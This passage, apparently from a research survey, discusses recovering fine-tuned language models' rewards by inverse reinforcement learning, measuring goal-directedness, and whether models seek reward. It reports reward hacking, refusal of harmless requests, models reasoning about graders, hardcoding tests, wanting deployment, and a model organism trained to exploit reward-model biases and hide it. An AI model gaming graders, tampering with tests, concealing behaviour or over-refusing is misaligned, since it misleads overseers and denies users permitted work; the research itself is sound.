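Training on the recovered reward regained 94% of the improvement in true reward, but removed only about half of the divergence. A model can therefore score nearly as well on the reward model while still differing noticeably from the model it was meant to reproduce. Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward. They break the recovered reward into features and look for those unusually active in known examples of reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing better work. Penalizing these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

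This method recovers R/β, so the exact optimum for the recovered reward matches the original model when the new penalty has weight 1. Reusing the original β can make the model favor high-reward outputs too strongly. In the test case with β = 0.5, the recovered rewards are 0, 2 and 4. Training on them with β = 0.5 again would raise the probability of C from 80% to 97%.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained a linear layer to score non-toxic text higher than toxic text. They used Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters, fine-tuned to be less toxic. The recovered rewards classified text correctly 84% and 89% of the time. However, the main experiment used labelled comments as ideal demonstrations, so these results partly measure how easily the layer could detect toxicity.

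The loss used by Joselowitz and colleagues keeps falling as the score gaps grow, so it can't determine the reward's scale. Sixty training epochs gave sixty reward functions, and eight of these performed similarly well but assigned scores of different sizes. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among several plausible rewards. But if the developer then trains with a fixed KL penalty, choosing a reward with larger gaps effectively weakens the penalty.

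*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It fixes the temperature, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of text features, and updates the distribution over five rounds of data. The distribution narrowed as the data accumulated, which shows growing certainty about the weights. The assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of those features could still be wrong.

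Retraining was a more demanding test. The model retrained with the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing repetitive, off-topic or broken text. Later rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did and kept the model on topic. Helpfulness was harder to recover. The inferred reward scored the fine-tuned model's response higher than the baseline's in 72.5% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

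Better classification doesn't always mean a more accurate reward. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or nearly tied. They measured its distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and overall level:

| Maximum-entropy method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from the true reward |
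|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on pairs with small or negative gaps | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on errors found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The method with the best classification score recovered a reward further from the true reward than the standard method did, although the paper's text states the opposite. In a retraining test, 6% of outputs were toxic with a failure-aware reward, 9% with a standard recovered reward and 4% with the true reward.

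The researchers in all four studies knew the training reward, so they could check their answers against it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to rely on retraining or on predictions for new prompts.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system seems to pursue a given goal. For a utility function U, they find the soft-optimal policy at every temperature and keep the one that best predicts the system's choices. The score is the average log probability of those choices under this policy, minus their average log probability under uniform guessing.

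In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time, and U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses a temperature (β as used here) of 1.44 and has an average log probability of −0.50. Uniform guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

With the temperature fixed at 1, the second mouse would have an average log probability of −0.13 under U and −0.018 under 2U, so it would seem more directed towards 2U. Fitting the temperature removes this difference, because doubling U doubles the best-fitting temperature. The measure therefore gives a reward and its double the same score, and treats β as part of how reliably the system pursues a goal.

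The fitted temperature can also be negative. A mouse that always runs from the cheese scores 0.69 too, so the score alone doesn't distinguish maximizing U from minimizing it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving worse-than-random behaviour a negative score if the difference matters.

The measure would be misleading if applied unchanged to a fine-tuned language model, because its starting point is a uniform policy. In the test case with two references, the model that gives C 53% of the time scores 0.09 for the training reward. The model that gives A 74% of the time scores 0.38, but with a negative temperature, as if it had been strongly optimized against the reward. Replacing the uniform policy with the correct reference for each model fixes this and gives β = 1 for both.

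MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on CliffWorld, a small grid where wind can push an agent over a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward also fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score stayed high when they searched for the best-fitting utility function instead. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

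Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such problems are unavoidable. Watching a mouse run to a piece of cheese doesn't show whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be objective. This is a good reason not to treat the best-fitting goal as the system's real one. We can still compare two goals specified in advance, for instance by replacing the cheese with other food and seeing which goal predicts the mouse's choices.

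### What counts as the objective

On one view, the objective is the reward alone, and β only measures how far training pursued it. The effect of resetting the reference supports this view. Several exact rounds with a strong penalty, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, give the same policy as one round with a weaker penalty. Lowering β is then equivalent to training for longer, and few people would say that a longer run gives a model a different objective.

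A model can reach the exact optimum of the regularized objective and still earn less than the maximum reward, so a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that training stopped early. In the first test case at β = 1, always giving C would raise the model's average reward from 1.35 to 2, but further training would undo that change. In tasks with several steps, changing β can also reverse which first action is more likely, so β affects more than the degree of optimization.

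On one view, the objective is the whole penalized expression, including the penalty, which explains why training would work against always giving C. An example from Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on reward shaping shows how much the choice can matter. On a political prompt, the base model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Training on those values with β = 1 produces the neutral answer 23% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. Training on 0 and 3 instead produces it 69% of the time and raises the average, still measured by the user's values, to 1.69.

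If the user's values alone are the objective, the second model does better, even though it was trained on different numbers. If the KL penalty also counts, the first model scores 1.16 and the second scores 0.69.

The penalized expression comes close to merely describing the policy, because it ranks policies only by their KL divergence from the tilted policy. In the test case with opposite rewards, the two developers' penalized expressions differ by the same amount, 0.61, for every policy, so they rank all policies identically. If the penalized expression is the objective, the developers had the same objective even though one rewarded C and the other A. The KL term also applies to a whole distribution of responses, so it is hard to see how a model could pursue it when choosing a single response.

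Some alignment researchers would rather describe the result as an updated distribution than as an agent with a goal. In the Bayesian derivation, fine-tuning works like a filter on the reference model's responses, and filtering them does not give the original model a new goal.

However, the soft-optimal delivery robot also has a tilted policy, and we readily describe it as trying to reach the depot. The formula fits both descriptions. The agent description becomes more useful when a model searches the web or talks with users, because its choices then affect what it sees next.

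### Doing what earns reward and wanting reward

Even a model that matches the optimum exactly may not have reward as its goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would take the reward and skip the pizza. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO.

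In these methods, the reward determines how much each update strengthens or weakens the behaviour that led to the reward. The network need not represent the reward or seek it. A model might give C because C is the polite answer, and the reward model might score C highly for the same reason. All the behavioural tests above would then show agreement with the reward, although nothing in the model refers to the reward model or its scores.

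*When is reward ever the optimization target* argues in reply that such training can itself produce an algorithm that seeks reward. Suppose the rewarded option occasionally changes without warning. A network can learn to switch after five failures, if it takes that many to make a change more likely than bad luck. The training method has no model of the environment, but the network behaves like a Bayesian agent that tracks where the reward is. This shows that reward-seeking can arise when tracking reward earns more reward, but not how often it does in language models.

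On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as forming beliefs about what a grader rewards and acting on them, whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Training checkpoints of several recent frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards, without special prompting. OpenAI considers this reasoning evidence of reward-seeking but a poor measure of it, because a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down.

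Cheating on tests is more ambiguous, because a model that hardcodes the answers to a programming test may want to pass the test without caring about the reward that follows. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* accepts this distinction but doubts that it makes training much safer, since a model determined to complete "the task" at all costs, including by tampering with tests, could be dangerous for similar reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other motives that training could favour, such as wanting each action to be reinforced, or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

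These motives can lead to the same behaviour during training, so researchers can only tell them apart in situations where they would lead to different actions. One test is to tell the model that the grader's preferences have changed. A reward-seeker should adapt, while a model that is polite out of habit should stay polite. However, a model that simply follows instructions might also adapt. Researchers can check such tests on models whose objective they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one such model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so.
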